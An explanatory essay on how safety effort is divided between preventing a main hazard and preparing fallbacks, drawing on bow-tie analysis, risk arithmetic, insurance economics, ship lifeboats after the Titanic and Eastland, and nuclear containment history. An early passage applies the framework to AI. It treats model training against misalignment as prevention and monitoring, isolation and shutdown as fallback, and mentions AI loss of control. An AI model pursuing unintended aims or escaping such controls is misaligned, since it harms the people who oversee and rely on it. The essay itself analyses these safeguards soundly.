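# Preventing the main hazard or preparing a fallback: how safety effort is divided in engineering and AI

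## Prevention, fallback and how to compare them

Prevention and fallback are the two ways to make a dangerous activity safer. Prevention makes the activity's main accident less likely. A fallback, or contingency measure, acts only once that accident has begun, and either stops it or limits the harm. Shipbuilders, nuclear engineers and rocket designers have long had to divide money, design effort and attention between the two, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. The choice is partly arithmetic, but it also depends on how easily one cause can defeat both measures, on the dangers that safety equipment itself creates, and on how people behave once they feel protected.

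The primary hazard of an activity is the main way it can cause serious harm as people normally carry it out. On a busy motorway, that is a heavy object moving fast among other heavy objects. The central event is the point that separates prevention from fallback. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top event*, a page of guidance for people who draw risk diagrams, places this point at the driver's loss of control of the car. Tyre checks before the journey are prevention because they make loss of control less likely. Anti-lock brakes and the airbag, both examples from the Authority's *Recovery controls*, are fallbacks because they act after it. The brakes keep the skid from involving other motorway users, while the airbag does not affect the skid but makes the crash less likely to kill. The risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk, which does not reach zero while the car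 is moving.

### The bow-tie and the choice of central event

Engineers draw this as a bow-tie diagram. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, the knot is the central event, which the handbook calls the "top event". Lines run from the threats on the left to the knot, and from the knot to the possible consequences on the right. Prevention barriers stand across the lines on the left, and mitigation barriers across those on the right. Each barrier can carry a note of what might weaken it and what controls that weakness. In a simple example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the knot is structural damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its magazine. The threats are an ignition source, a build-up of heat and an explosive atmosphere, and the consequences range from injured crew to the loss of the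 ship.

The diagram sorts measures by their position relative to the central event (the knot), not by their nature, and the analyst chooses where to place that event. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises analysts to move it left or right if the diagram misses the part of the risk they care about.

When a cooling-water pipe breaks in a nuclear power station, emergency pumps send water to the reactor core. If they fail, the fuel overheats and melts. An analyst who treats the broken pipe as the central event must count the pumps as a fallback. If the central event is the core melt instead, the same pumps count as prevention, and the fallback is the building that holds in the radioactive material. Anti-lock brakes are reclassified in the same way when the central event is a collision instead of a skid.

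A statement such as "this industry relies on prevention" has no definite meaning until someone names the event to be prevented. Comparing industries also requires events at similar points in the sequence, near where the main harm starts. For a passenger ship that event is the sinking, and for an AI model a reasonable choice is the moment when the model acts against its instructions. With that choice, prevention consists mostly of model-level safeguards, which are training and design meant to make the model itself behave as intended. They mainly target misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. System-level safeguards (access limits, isolation, monitoring, shutdown) count as fallback because they are meant to limit the harm even if the model misbehaves. If the analyst instead chooses the moment when a model breaks into somebody else's computer, isolation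 becomes prevention. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control, comes much later in the sequence.

### Two rankings that start with prevention

Safety engineers often work from a ranked list of measures, and two such lists are standard. Public-health officials use the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for dangers at work. It has five levels:

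1. elimination, such as changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical
2. substitution, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink
3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation
4. administrative controls, such as training, job rotation and rest breaks
5. personal protective equipment, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators

The order mostly reflects how much each level depends on people. Elimination removes the hazard, and the next two levels require little of the worker. A respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly and consistently, and the employer has to inspect it, replace it and train people to use it. According to the CDC, elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but they can be the hardest to adopt once it is running. Protective equipment may look cheap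 at first but cost a good deal over the years.

The other list comes from weapons engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, requires a programme to eliminate a hazard if it can. If it cannot, the programme has to work down an order of precedence: to change the design, add engineered features or devices, add warning devices, and finally rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, had much the same order in four steps. The edition in force is a 2023 revision, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

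The Department of Defense says programmes should avoid relying on the bottom step alone (signs, procedures, training and protective equipment) where a mishap could kill or cause severe injury. It also does not allow programmes to record a hazard as "eliminated" because of training, warnings or protective equipment, however much of these they use.

Both lists only partly rank prevention above fallback. The top step is pure prevention, but below it, the Department of Defense lets a design change or a device reduce the severity of a mishap, its probability, or both. An airbag is a fallback, but it counts as a device, so it outranks a warning light that might have kept the driver out of the skid. The lower steps rank measures by how little they depend on somebody doing the right thing at the right moment. A fallback that works by itself ranks high, but many rank low because people use them rarely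 and in a hurry, so they need a trained crew, a recent drill and equipment in good repair.

The Department's risk matrix gives a modest reason for fallbacks. It combines four severity categories with six probability levels. A mishap counts as catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of $10 million or more, and as improbable, roughly, if its chance is below one in a million. A hazard that is both still counts as a medium risk. Unless a programme eliminates the hazard, it can reduce the risk to "low" only by making the mishap less severe.

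### Defence in depth

A ranked list shows what to try first, but not whether to stop there. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several successive layers of protection so that a later layer catches the failure of an earlier one. The nuclear industry has made this into a formal scheme with five levels and numerical targets.

CCPS and EI explain the principle through the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, who studied how large accidents happen. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its holes are weaknesses that constantly change in size and position. An accident can happen only when the holes in every slice line up. On this view, even an excellent preventive measure has holes, which is the basic case for having a fallback.

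Extra slices can easily add less protection than they appear to. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns against judging protection by the number of barriers in a diagram, and gives two examples from driving. Any particular tyre defect might be detectable by only one of three apparent barriers: the driver's glance, a pressure sensor or a garage inspection. A smoke warning and a fire extinguisher, which also look like separate barriers, are effective only if both work, because the driver is unlikely to reach for the extinguisher without first noticing the fire.

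### The arithmetic of dividing a budget

Suppose the central event happens f times a year on average, and that when it happens the fallback fails with probability q. Full harm needs both, so

harm rate = f × q.

If the central event happens once in a hundred years (f = 0.01) and the fallback fails one time in a hundred (q = 0.01), full harm occurs 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Halving either f or q reduces this to once in 20,000 years. If a fallback saves only some people, q can stand for the share of the harm it fails to prevent, and the formula still gives the expected loss.

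Nothing in the product favours prevention, so prevention deserves more of the budget only if it achieves a larger reduction for the same money.

In an invented example, a company has 10 units to spend. Spending x units on prevention divides f by (1 + x/2), and spending y units on fallback divides q by (1 + y/4). The first unit of prevention therefore adds a half to its divisor, twice as much as the first unit of fallback adds.

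| Units on prevention : fallback | f divided by | q divided by | Harm divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 : 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 : 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 : 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 : 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 : 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Spending all the money on prevention cuts harm 6-fold, and spending it all on fallback cuts harm 3.5-fold. A 6:4 split between prevention and fallback cuts harm 8-fold, the most of any split. Even an equal split would cut harm 7.875-fold, more than prevention alone, although the first money the company spends reduces harm more if it goes to prevention.

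This is because each further unit of prevention achieves a smaller proportional gain. With x units already spent on prevention, one more multiplies the total reduction by 1 + 1/(2 + x). With y units already spent on fallback, one more multiplies it by 1 + 1/(4 + y). The first unit of prevention therefore multiplies the reduction by 1.5, and the first unit of fallback by 1.25, so the company should start with prevention. After two units of prevention, the next unit of either multiplies the reduction by 1.25, and the company should divide the rest of its spending evenly. With ten units, it should spend six on prevention and four on fallback. A company with only two units should spend both on prevention and have no fallback.

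This result depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that every unit of prevention halves f, no matter how many came before, and every two units of fallback halve q. Then ten units of prevention cut harm 1,024-fold, the 6:4 split cuts it only 256-fold, and the company should spend everything on prevention. Diminishing returns seem the more natural guess, because engineers tend to fix the cheap and obvious causes first, but they are still a guess. Someone who argues for spending everything on prevention or everything on fallback in a particular field is in effect claiming that returns don't diminish there.

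### When one cause defeats both layers

Multiplying f by q also assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail in the accident than at any other time, which is often false. Ice on the motorway, for example, can both start a skid and leave the anti-lock brakes with little grip. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats two or more layers at once. CCPS and EI give examples that are probably more frequent, such as too little money or late maintenance, which can weaken many barriers at the same time.

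Let b be the share of central events whose cause also disables the fallback. In those cases harm is certain. In the rest, a share of 1 − b, the fallback fails with its ordinary probability q. So

harm rate = f × (b + (1 − b)q).

With f = 0.01 a year and q = 0.01 as before, and b = 0.1, the bracketed term is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The harm rate is then 0.00109 a year, or about once in 920 years. That is about 11 times the estimate made by treating the layers as independent, which was 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

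The correction also changes which improvements are most worthwhile. With b at 0.1, halving q lowers the harm rate by only 4%, and even reducing q to zero, so that the fallback never fails for a reason of its own, lowers it by 8%. Halving b lowers it by 45%. A company in this position should stop improving the fallback's ordinary reliability and spend the money on separating it from whatever causes the accident, such as by giving it its own power supply, a different maintenance crew or a different physical principle.

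Halving f still halves the harm if the preventive measure removes causes of every kind in equal proportion, but it may not do so. Suppose it removes half of all central events, all of them mild ones that the fallback could have handled. The events that also disable the fallback still occur at a rate of 0.001 a year, so the harm rate falls only from 0.00109 to 0.00104, even though there are half as many accidents.

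### When the fallback does harm of its own

A safety measure can create a new danger, called an induced hazard. The CDC tells employers to compare the risks of a substitute material with those of the original before they switch. The Department of Defense similarly notes that the best measure for one engineering discipline may create hazards in another. Fallbacks are especially likely to create induced hazards because many of them store energy, add weight or can go off at the wrong time, and these dangers are present even when no accident happens.

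Write h for the rate of equally serious harm that the fallback itself causes. Without a fallback every central event leads to harm, so the rate is f. With one, and leaving common causes aside, it is f × q + h. The fallback is worth having only if

h < f × (1 − q),

that is, if it averts more harm than it causes. With f = 0.01 and q = 0.01 it averts 0.0099 harms a year. A fallback that itself does comparable harm once in 5,000 years (h = 0.0002) is then an obvious bargain.

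If prevention improves a hundredfold, f falls to 0.0001. The same fallback then averts only 0.000099 harms a year but still causes 0.0002, so it causes more harm than it prevents. Leaving out a fallback can therefore be justified, but only with good evidence about f. The case for doing so is weakest in a new activity, where nobody has yet seen enough of the central event to know its rate.

A related effect is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel protected. A driver with better brakes drives faster, for example, so f rises as q falls. If a fallback halves q but its users respond by doubling f, the harm rate does not change.

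### What insurance does to each kind of effort

The sums so far assume a single planner who wants as little harm as possible. Economists have also studied people who pay for their own protection and can buy insurance. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, gave the two kinds of protection the names economists still use. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm may do. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire. With the loss-making event as the central event, self-protection closely matches prevention and self-insurance closely matches fallback. Market insurance differs from both because it pays money after a loss but doesn't prevent the accident or limit the damage.

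Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, writes out the original model. A person has wealth w and faces a possible loss L. Spending e on self-protection lowers the probability of the loss, p(e). The person chooses e to make expected utility as large as possible:

p(e) × u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e),

where u measures how much the person values a given amount of money. The gain from a lower p is the gap between the two outcomes, u(w − e) − u(w − e − L), times the drop in probability. The cost is e, and the person pays it in both outcomes, the bad one included. Self-protection therefore makes the worst case slightly worse: the unlucky person has paid for the alarm and lost the goods as well.

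According to the literature summary in *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles* (2024), Konrad and Skaperdas found in 1993 that greater risk aversion increases self-insurance, but the results for self-protection were less clear. This is surprising because one would expect cautious people to put more effort into both.

Market insurance displaces self-insurance because both move money from the good outcome to the bad one. When premiums rise, people put more effort into reducing the size of the loss. The effect of market insurance on self-protection, by contrast, depends on whether the insurer can see and reward the effort people put into it.

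Suppose a household has a 10% chance of a $1,000 burglary loss this year, and a $30 alarm would cut that chance to 5%. Full insurance at a fair price costs $100. If the insurer cannot tell who has an alarm, the household pays the same premium and recovers its loss with or without one, so it gains nothing by spending $30 on the alarm, a problem known as moral hazard. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, give the general reason, which is that the main effect of such insurance is "to narrow the differences between incomes in different states", and that difference was the whole motive for prevention.

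If the insurer can check, the fair premium drops to $50, which saves the household $20 more than the alarm costs. Insurance may even lead the household to take more precautions than it would uninsured. Without cover, a household that buys an alarm could still lose $1,030 in total, which might put off a cautious buyer. With cover and the lower premium, it pays $80 in total and faces no further risk. In this case insurance and self-protection are complements, meaning that people buy more of one when they have the other.

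Forty years later, Ehrlich and Yong Yin restated both results in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* Self-insurance is by its nature a substitute for market insurance. Self-protection can be a substitute or a complement, depending on whether insurers monitor it and lower premiums in return, which they thought "rather unlikely" for typical health policies. The self-insurance result looks more robust. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls the possible complementarity surprising and tests how far it holds under a different theory of choice. The literature review in *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) describes a later model, with another measure of risk, in which more expensive insurance never reduced prevention, so the complementarity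 did not appear.

A fallback can weaken the motive for prevention, much as insurance does. For a company that bears the cost of any harm that gets through, halving f from 0.01 to 0.005 prevents 0.005 harms a year if there is no fallback. With a fallback that fails one time in a hundred (q = 0.01), the same work prevents only 0.00005 harms a year, so the company has a hundredth of the financial incentive to do it. Spending less on prevention is sensible if q really is 0.01. But if one cause in ten also disables the fallback, the preventive work is worth about 11 times what the company thinks, and it will do too little of it.

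## Lifeboats on passenger ships

The main hazard on a passenger ship is sinking. Watertight walls, iceberg warnings and a stable hull help prevent it, and lifeboats are a fallback. Regulators pressed hard for more lifeboats after 1912. In 1915, the Eastland capsized at a quay in Chicago, and its lifeboats may have contributed. After 2000, regulators shifted their emphasis towards prevention.

### The rules after the Titanic

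The *Titanic* had lifeboat space for 1,178 people but was carrying about 2,200 when it struck an iceberg in April 1912. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* reports that 829 passengers and 694 crew died. The ship's owners had complied with British rules, which set the number of lifeboats by tonnage. The top class on the scale began at 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* measured more than 46,000.

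An essay in GG Archives' *Lessons from the Titanic Disaster* argues that more boats or rafts would have saved many more lives. That is probably right, but they would have saved fewer people than there were missing seats. Only about 700 people survived, so several hundred of the existing seats went unused, and the crew were still struggling with the last two boats when the ship went down. Launching extra boats would have taken more time or more trained crew.

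The British and American inquiries both called for boats for everyone aboard. They also called for better watertight subdivision to help prevent sinking. Bulkheads are steel walls that divide a ship's hull into compartments, so that a hole floods only some of them. The *Titanic*'s bulkheads were too low, and as the bow sank, water spilled over them from one compartment into the next. According to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*, British regulations later required taller bulkheads, improved pumps and better compartments, and an Act of 1914 gave the Board of Trade more power to inspect ships.

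In January 1914 the maritime powers signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. It covered lifeboats, the division of hulls into watertight compartments, radio, and a permanent patrol to report ice in the North Atlantic. The patrol is a form of prevention, while radio is both prevention and fallback, since it can carry an ice warning before a collision and a distress call after one. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned, but later versions of SOLAS still govern passenger ships on international voyages.

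The response to the *Titanic* included a good deal of prevention for ocean liners, but it focused more on lifeboats for ships on the Great Lakes of North America.

### The Eastland

In the United States, the main new law was the Seamen's Act, which President Wilson signed in March 1915. Among other things, it required passenger ships to carry more lifeboats and rafts. While Congress was debating it, a Detroit steamship executive, A. A. Schantz, told a Senate committee that the extra weight would make ships top-heavy and probably capsize one on the Great Lakes.

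On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over at its quay in the Chicago River, with about 2,570 people aboard for a company picnic. Christensen (2015), in *Remembering the Eastland*, counts 844 dead, including 841 passengers, which is more passengers than died on the *Titanic*.

The cause was lack of stability, which engineers measure by metacentric height. When a ship leans, the upward push of the water shifts towards the low side. A vertical line through that push crosses the ship's centreline at a point called the metacentre. The metacentric height, GM, is the distance of this point above the ship's centre of gravity. For small angles of lean,

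righting moment = ship's weight × GM × sin(angle).

A heavy object on an upper deck raises the centre of gravity, which reduces GM. Full water tanks at the bottom of the hull normally increase GM, but if a tank is only half full, the water runs to the low side when the ship leans and makes the lean worse. If GM falls below zero, the ship cannot stay upright.

A shipyard known for freighters completed the *Eastland* in 1903. According to Christensen, the yard calculated GM for the original design, then apparently shortened the ship by 60 feet and added a passenger deck. The law did not require an inclining test, in which engineers move known weights across the deck and measure how far the ship leans, and nobody did one after these changes.

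Her ballast system was crude. She had to enter shallow harbours, so the designers gave her ten ballast tanks that the crew could fill once she reached deep water. The crew could not pump water from one side to the other, or fill one side while emptying the other. The tanks had no gauges, and the engineers judged the amount of water mainly by how long the pumps had run.

Sources disagree about how early the ship became dangerous. Christensen traces the trouble to the original design. The transport historian George Hilton wrote the most detailed study of the ship. Stanford University Press's summary of it (1995) describes her as stable when new but only marginally stable after changes during her first season. By both accounts, she was a known risk from 1904. That July, she nearly capsized with 3,000 people aboard. A *Chicago Tribune* report, reprinted in US Deadly Events' *Crowded SS Steamer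 Eastland rolls-over at dock, Chicago, IL*, blamed an unusually large crowd and less water ballast than usual. Both conditions probably recurred in 1915.

### What the owners added in 1915

Published accounts give different numbers of lifeboats for the *Eastland*, mostly because some report the total and others the last addition. The ship had six lifeboats when new. Its owners added two in 1905 and three more in early July 1915, for a total of eleven. They also added six life rafts that July, bringing the rafts to 37. Smithsonian magazine's comparison of the six boats in the original design with the eleven boats and 37 rafts of 1915 therefore covers twelve years of additions, some made before the *Titanic* disaster. The equipment added in July weighed an estimated 10 to 14 tons. That spring the owners had laid 30 to 60 tons of concrete over rotting wood on two lower decks.

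The owners added the boats to raise the *Eastland*'s passenger limit. They were not yet required to add them, because the Seamen's Act would not take effect until November. In April 1912 the head of the federal Steamboat Inspection Service had told inspectors to judge lifeboat space by the number of passengers instead of by tonnage, and the ship's limit had fallen from 2,200 to 2,000 passengers for the 1913 season. With the July equipment aboard, an inspector approved 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. Even then, Christensen puts the rated capacity of the boats and rafts at 776 people, about three in ten of the people the ship was allowed to carry.

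Three weeks later the ship was loaded to the new limit for the first time. Marine Review (1915), a trade journal, judged that most of the evidence pointed to empty or nearly empty tanks. The day after the disaster, the Sunday Oregonian (1915) carried a report that the crew had meant to fill them in deep water.

Soon after 7 a.m. the ship began to lean to port, away from the quay. The chief engineer, Joseph Erickson, let in water to correct the lean. Twice the ship came upright from leans of 10 to 15 degrees, but the third time it kept tipping. At about 30 degrees the river poured in through hatches and open portholes, and past 45 degrees the ship rolled onto its side in about two minutes. The crew had no time to launch any lifeboats. According to a dispatch in Marine Review, the boats slid from their places as the ship went over and swept people into the water.

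### How much the boats mattered

Lochbaum, in *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*, thinks the *Eastland* very probably would not have capsized if the *Titanic* had not sunk, and uses the case to warn the nuclear industry about well-meant safety measures. Hilton similarly blamed a poor design that the post-*Titanic* measures had made top-heavy, and his publisher's summary calls the July changes the final straw. The Shipyard Blog's *Did the Titanic Help Sink the Eastland?* accepts that the boats were the final straw but holds that the ship was doomed long before. The Marine Review dispatch denied that the Seamen's Act had any bearing on the case, though its writer was plainly hostile to the law.

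The stability figures narrow the disagreement. Smithsonian magazine quotes Hilton as saying that a fully loaded ship of this kind normally has a GM of two to four feet. The magazine puts the *Eastland*'s GM at four inches by the day of the disaster, but gives no source. If that figure is right, the ship had between a sixth and a twelfth of the normal resistance to leaning.

The boats' part in that loss can be estimated roughly. A hull 265 feet long and 38 feet wide, drawing 14 feet and filling about half of the box with those dimensions, displaces about 2,200 tons. If the 12 tons of new boats and rafts sat 25 feet above the centre of gravity (a guess), they raised it by 12 × 25 / 2,200 feet, or a little over an inch and a half. That would have made little difference to a ship with a normal GM of 24 inches. The *Eastland* would have had a GM of about five and a half inches without the new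 equipment and four with it, so the equipment removed more than a quarter of her remaining GM. It is therefore defensible both to call the boats "the last straw" and to say that the ship was "doomed long before".

The new boats also allowed more passengers aboard. Marine Review put the weight of the 2,572 people on the ship at 193 tons, or 150 pounds each. If the limit would otherwise have stayed at the 2,000 passengers of 1913, the new equipment let another 500 on board. They weighed over 37 tons, three times as much as the equipment, and many of them would have been standing on the upper decks. The fallback equipment therefore probably did more harm by allowing a bigger crowd than by adding its own weight.

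The courts settled on a different cause. In 1935 a federal appeals court upheld findings that Erickson had mishandled the ballast tanks and that the ship was seaworthy if properly handled. The ruling is weaker evidence of the cause than it looks, because the case was about whether the owner could limit its liability, and the judges had to accept the findings of fact if any substantial evidence supported them, as FitzHenry (1935) explains in *The Eastland*. Erickson had also died during the proceedings, and Hilton thought him a convenient man to blame.

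Full ballast tanks would quite possibly have kept the ship upright even with the lifeboats aboard, and leaving off the concrete or having a smaller crowd might have done the same. When several conditions are each necessary, none of them contributed a definite percentage of the result. How much the lifeboats contributed remains in dispute partly for this reason, and partly because no one published a test of the ship before and after July 1915.

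Inspectors counted lifeboats, but the rules did not require anyone to check how the boats affected the ship's stability. At the federal inquiry, the Secretary of Commerce asked the inspector in charge of the Cleveland district whether his staff could calculate the metacentric height, a measure of stability, of the ships there. He said they could not, and that he thought it should be part of the job. So no official had the means to check whether the boats prevented more harm than they caused.

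Prevention received more attention afterwards. Within two weeks, Chicago was demanding stability tests. On the steamer *Christopher Columbus*, workers moved 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each to one side of the upper decks. The ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts aboard considered acceptable. A 1917 law tightened control over passenger limits. Federal review of ship plans by naval architects also became law, but took longer.

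### Deaths in lifeboat drills

Lifeboats can also do harm without capsizing the ship. The *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) covers ten years of accident records from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. In that period, accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear killed 12 professional seafarers and injured 87, all during drills or tests. The two other deadliest kinds of accident, those in enclosed spaces and falls overboard, each killed the same number.

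MAIB puts the 12 deaths at 16% of all lives lost on merchant ships in its data. It appears to have divided 12 by the 73 deaths from other causes. The correct share of all 85 deaths is 14%, which makes little difference to the argument.

Seven of the 12 died when release hooks failed. A lifeboat hangs from two hooks, one at each end. Since 1986 new ships have had to carry hooks that the crew can open while the boat's weight is still on them, which helps when waves keep the ropes tight. In a typical design, a rotating cam holds the tail of the hook shut. If the crew do not turn the cam fully back when they hoist the boat after a drill, the load can push it round, and the hook may open without warning at any time before the next launch. One end of the boat then drops, often tearing the other end loose. The requirement was meant to make the fallback work better, but it also introduced a new cause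 of fatal accidents.

MAIB had also heard that some crews no longer thought drills were safe. If they avoid drills, they will be less able to launch the boats in an emergency. MAIB asked whether ships still needed lifeboats. It argued that boats that can sail long distances made sense when nobody could call for help, but a modern ship can send an automatic distress signal, and other craft could keep people alive until rescuers arrive.

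The study measures the deaths lifeboats cause but provides very little evidence of how many lives they save. Its records contained no emergency evacuation by lifeboat from a British ship, although MAIB mentions the cruise ship *Sun Vista*, from which everyone escaped in calm water in 1999. Ten years of records is weak evidence about a measure meant for rare disasters. Lifeboats caused 1.2 deaths a year, so saving one crew of 24 every 20 years would offset them. The alternative to a lifeboat is another kind of survival craft, so that crew would count only if simpler rafts could not have saved them. The figures also cover only professional seafarers, and a passenger ship has far more people to save in one accident.

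Regulators kept lifeboats but changed the rules for their release hooks and for drills. Since 2006, crews have not had to be aboard a lifeboat while it is lowered for a drill. Rules adopted in 2011 required shipowners to replace or modify unsafe hooks by July 2019 at the latest, and since 2020 binding standards have covered who may inspect and repair the equipment. Other equipment was dangerous too. In 2013, a corroded wire broke during a drill on the cruise ship *Thomson Majesty*, and five crew members died.

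### The ship as its own lifeboat

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for SOLAS, had meanwhile begun its own review in 2000 because it was concerned about the size of new cruise ships. IMO's *Passenger ships* describes the difficulty of moving elderly and injured passengers from lifeboats into rescue ships, and of finding and picking up thousands of people with no experience of the sea. On this view, everyone could still be in danger even after a perfect evacuation.

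The review ended in 2006 with new SOLAS rules that took effect in July 2010. They put more weight on preventing accidents and on designing ships so that people can stay aboard after one, following an old maxim, "a ship is its own best lifeboat". The main new idea is the casualty threshold, the amount of damage a ship must be designed to survive and still return safely to port. For flooding, the threshold is the loss of any one watertight compartment. If the damage is within the threshold, passengers wait in safe areas with essential services while the ship heads for port under its own power. This requires duplicate propulsion and other systems, placed so that one fire or flood does not disable both sets.

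If a fire exceeds the threshold, the essential systems must keep working for at least three hours so that people can evacuate in an orderly way. The rules apply to new ships that are at least 120 metres long or have three or more main fire zones. Many older ships therefore still sail without these features.

If the central event is the fire or collision rather than the sinking, the damaged ship is the first fallback and the lifeboats are the second. The ship has an advantage over the lifeboats because the crew use its engines, pumps and power supply every day and will notice many faults long before an emergency.

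One objection is that some accidents exceed any threshold. On 13 January 2012 the *Costa Concordia*, which had entered service in 2006, before the new rules, hit a rock off the Italian island of Giglio with more than 4,200 people aboard. The rock tore open several adjoining compartments, the engines and main power failed, and the captain delayed the order to abandon ship for more than an hour. The wind pushed the ship back towards the island, where it grounded and leaned over. Thirty-two people died.

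Duplicate engines and power supplies might have given the *Concordia*'s crew more control, but a ship designed to reach port with one flooded compartment may not reach it with several. The ship could not serve as a refuge, and most of those aboard reached land in lifeboats. That evacuation is a strong argument for keeping lifeboats, despite the 12 deaths in lifeboat accidents that MAIB recorded over ten years.

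The accident is a weaker argument for lifeboats in their present form. As the ship leaned further, the crew could no longer launch some of the boats, so the flooding that made the boats necessary also made some of them unusable, as on the *Eastland*. The boats that were launched had to travel only a few hundred metres, which fits MAIB's claim that survivors now rarely need a craft that can make a voyage. Ships built under the 2010 rules must still carry more than enough boats and rafts for everyone aboard.

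## Core damage and containment at nuclear power stations

The inspectors who approved the *Eastland* could not calculate how extra lifeboats affected the ship. Nuclear regulators have had estimates since the 1970s of how often core damage happens and how often containment then fails, but they still disagree about how much prevention and how much containment a power station needs.

The main hazard of a nuclear power station is the radioactive material in its fuel. Core damage means that the fuel overheats and starts to break up or melt. If core damage is the central event, emergency cooling is prevention, and the containment building and evacuation plans are fallbacks. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated power stations until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

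### How a core is damaged

A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown, or nearly 200 megawatts, and about 1.5% an hour later. According to Idaho National Laboratory in the US, it is enough to melt the fuel and its metal casing. Even after an hour, it can boil away about 18 litres of water a second.

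Core damage therefore usually begins after the reactor has shut down:

1. A pipe breaks, a valve sticks open or the normal pumps stop, and the core loses water faster than the pumps replace it.
2. The water level falls below the top of the fuel.
3. The metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, overheat and react with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, and also hydrogen, which can explode.
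4. The fuel melts and may then melt through the steel vessel that holds it.

Emergency cooling is meant to keep the fuel under water. High-pressure pumps inject water while the reactor is still under pressure, and larger low-pressure pumps take over once the pressure has fallen. When their storage tanks run low, the pumps draw up water that has spilled onto the containment floor and return it to the reactor. Most of the pumps need electricity, which diesel generators supply if the grid fails.

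The containment building is a sealed shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. It is the last of four physical barriers, after the ceramic fuel, the cladding and the steel cooling circuit. Sprays, pools of water or, at some stations, baskets of ice condense the steam inside the building and keep the pressure down.

### The five levels of defence

The nuclear industry's formal scheme of defence in depth covers procedures as well as barriers. Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin for Decision-Making Purposes*, list the five levels that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1996:

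1. preventing abnormal operation and failures
2. controlling abnormal operation and detecting failures
3. controlling accidents within the design basis, meaning the accidents that designers must show the station can withstand
4. controlling severe conditions, both by stopping the accident from getting worse and by limiting its consequences
5. limiting the harm from a large release of radioactive material, for example by evacuation

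The first three levels are mainly prevention, the fourth covers measures taken both before and after core damage, and the fifth is fallback. Emergency cooling belongs mostly to the third level.

American officials once used three lines of defence but disagreed about where emergency cooling belonged. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* quotes two versions. In 1967 Clifford Beck of the AEC put emergency cooling in the second line, among the systems that keep mishaps from becoming major accidents. In 1971 the AEC staff put it in the third line, among the systems that limit the consequences of serious accidents. The versions differed only in their central event, which was a major accident for Beck and a broken pipe for the staff.

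### How the emphasis moved to emergency cooling

Until the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission treated containment as a fallback that would work whatever happened to the core. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this confidence faded as reactors grew. In older, smaller reactors, experts expected the containment building to hold even if the core melted through its vessel. The new reactors were much larger and gave off more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor, a scenario engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome", or set off an explosion that broke the building open.

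In June 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviewed each application, asked what would happen if the core melted at a planned reactor called Dresden III. According to a longer NRC history of the period, General Electric and Westinghouse both relied on preventing a melt. General Electric had no technical solution if the emergency cooling failed, so it agreed to add another system for flooding the core. Westinghouse was to build Indian Point II in New York State, three times as large as the reactor already there. It offered a water-cooled "core catcher" to collect molten fuel, but did not regard it as a proven safeguard.

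The Committee drafted a letter calling for more reliable emergency cooling to prevent a core melt, and for reactors that could withstand a melt without emergency cooling. The AEC's commissioners asked the Committee to withhold the letter and offered to set up a task force. They thought a melt was very unlikely and that better emergency cooling was the best way to keep it unlikely. They also worried about public opposition and about disrupting a boom in reactor orders.

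The task force reported in October 1967. It considered a core melt unlikely, but accepted that containment could fail if the emergency cooling did. The AEC could therefore no longer count on containment as an independent fallback, and protecting the public now depended mainly on preventing a melt.

In terms of f × q, the AEC had learned that q was much higher than it had assumed, so it tried to lower f. That was reasonable if cooling was easier to improve than containment. But the choice was risky because the AEC had little experimental evidence that emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. It had been planning a reactor to test this since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind schedule, and the AEC moved money from it to work on a different type of reactor.

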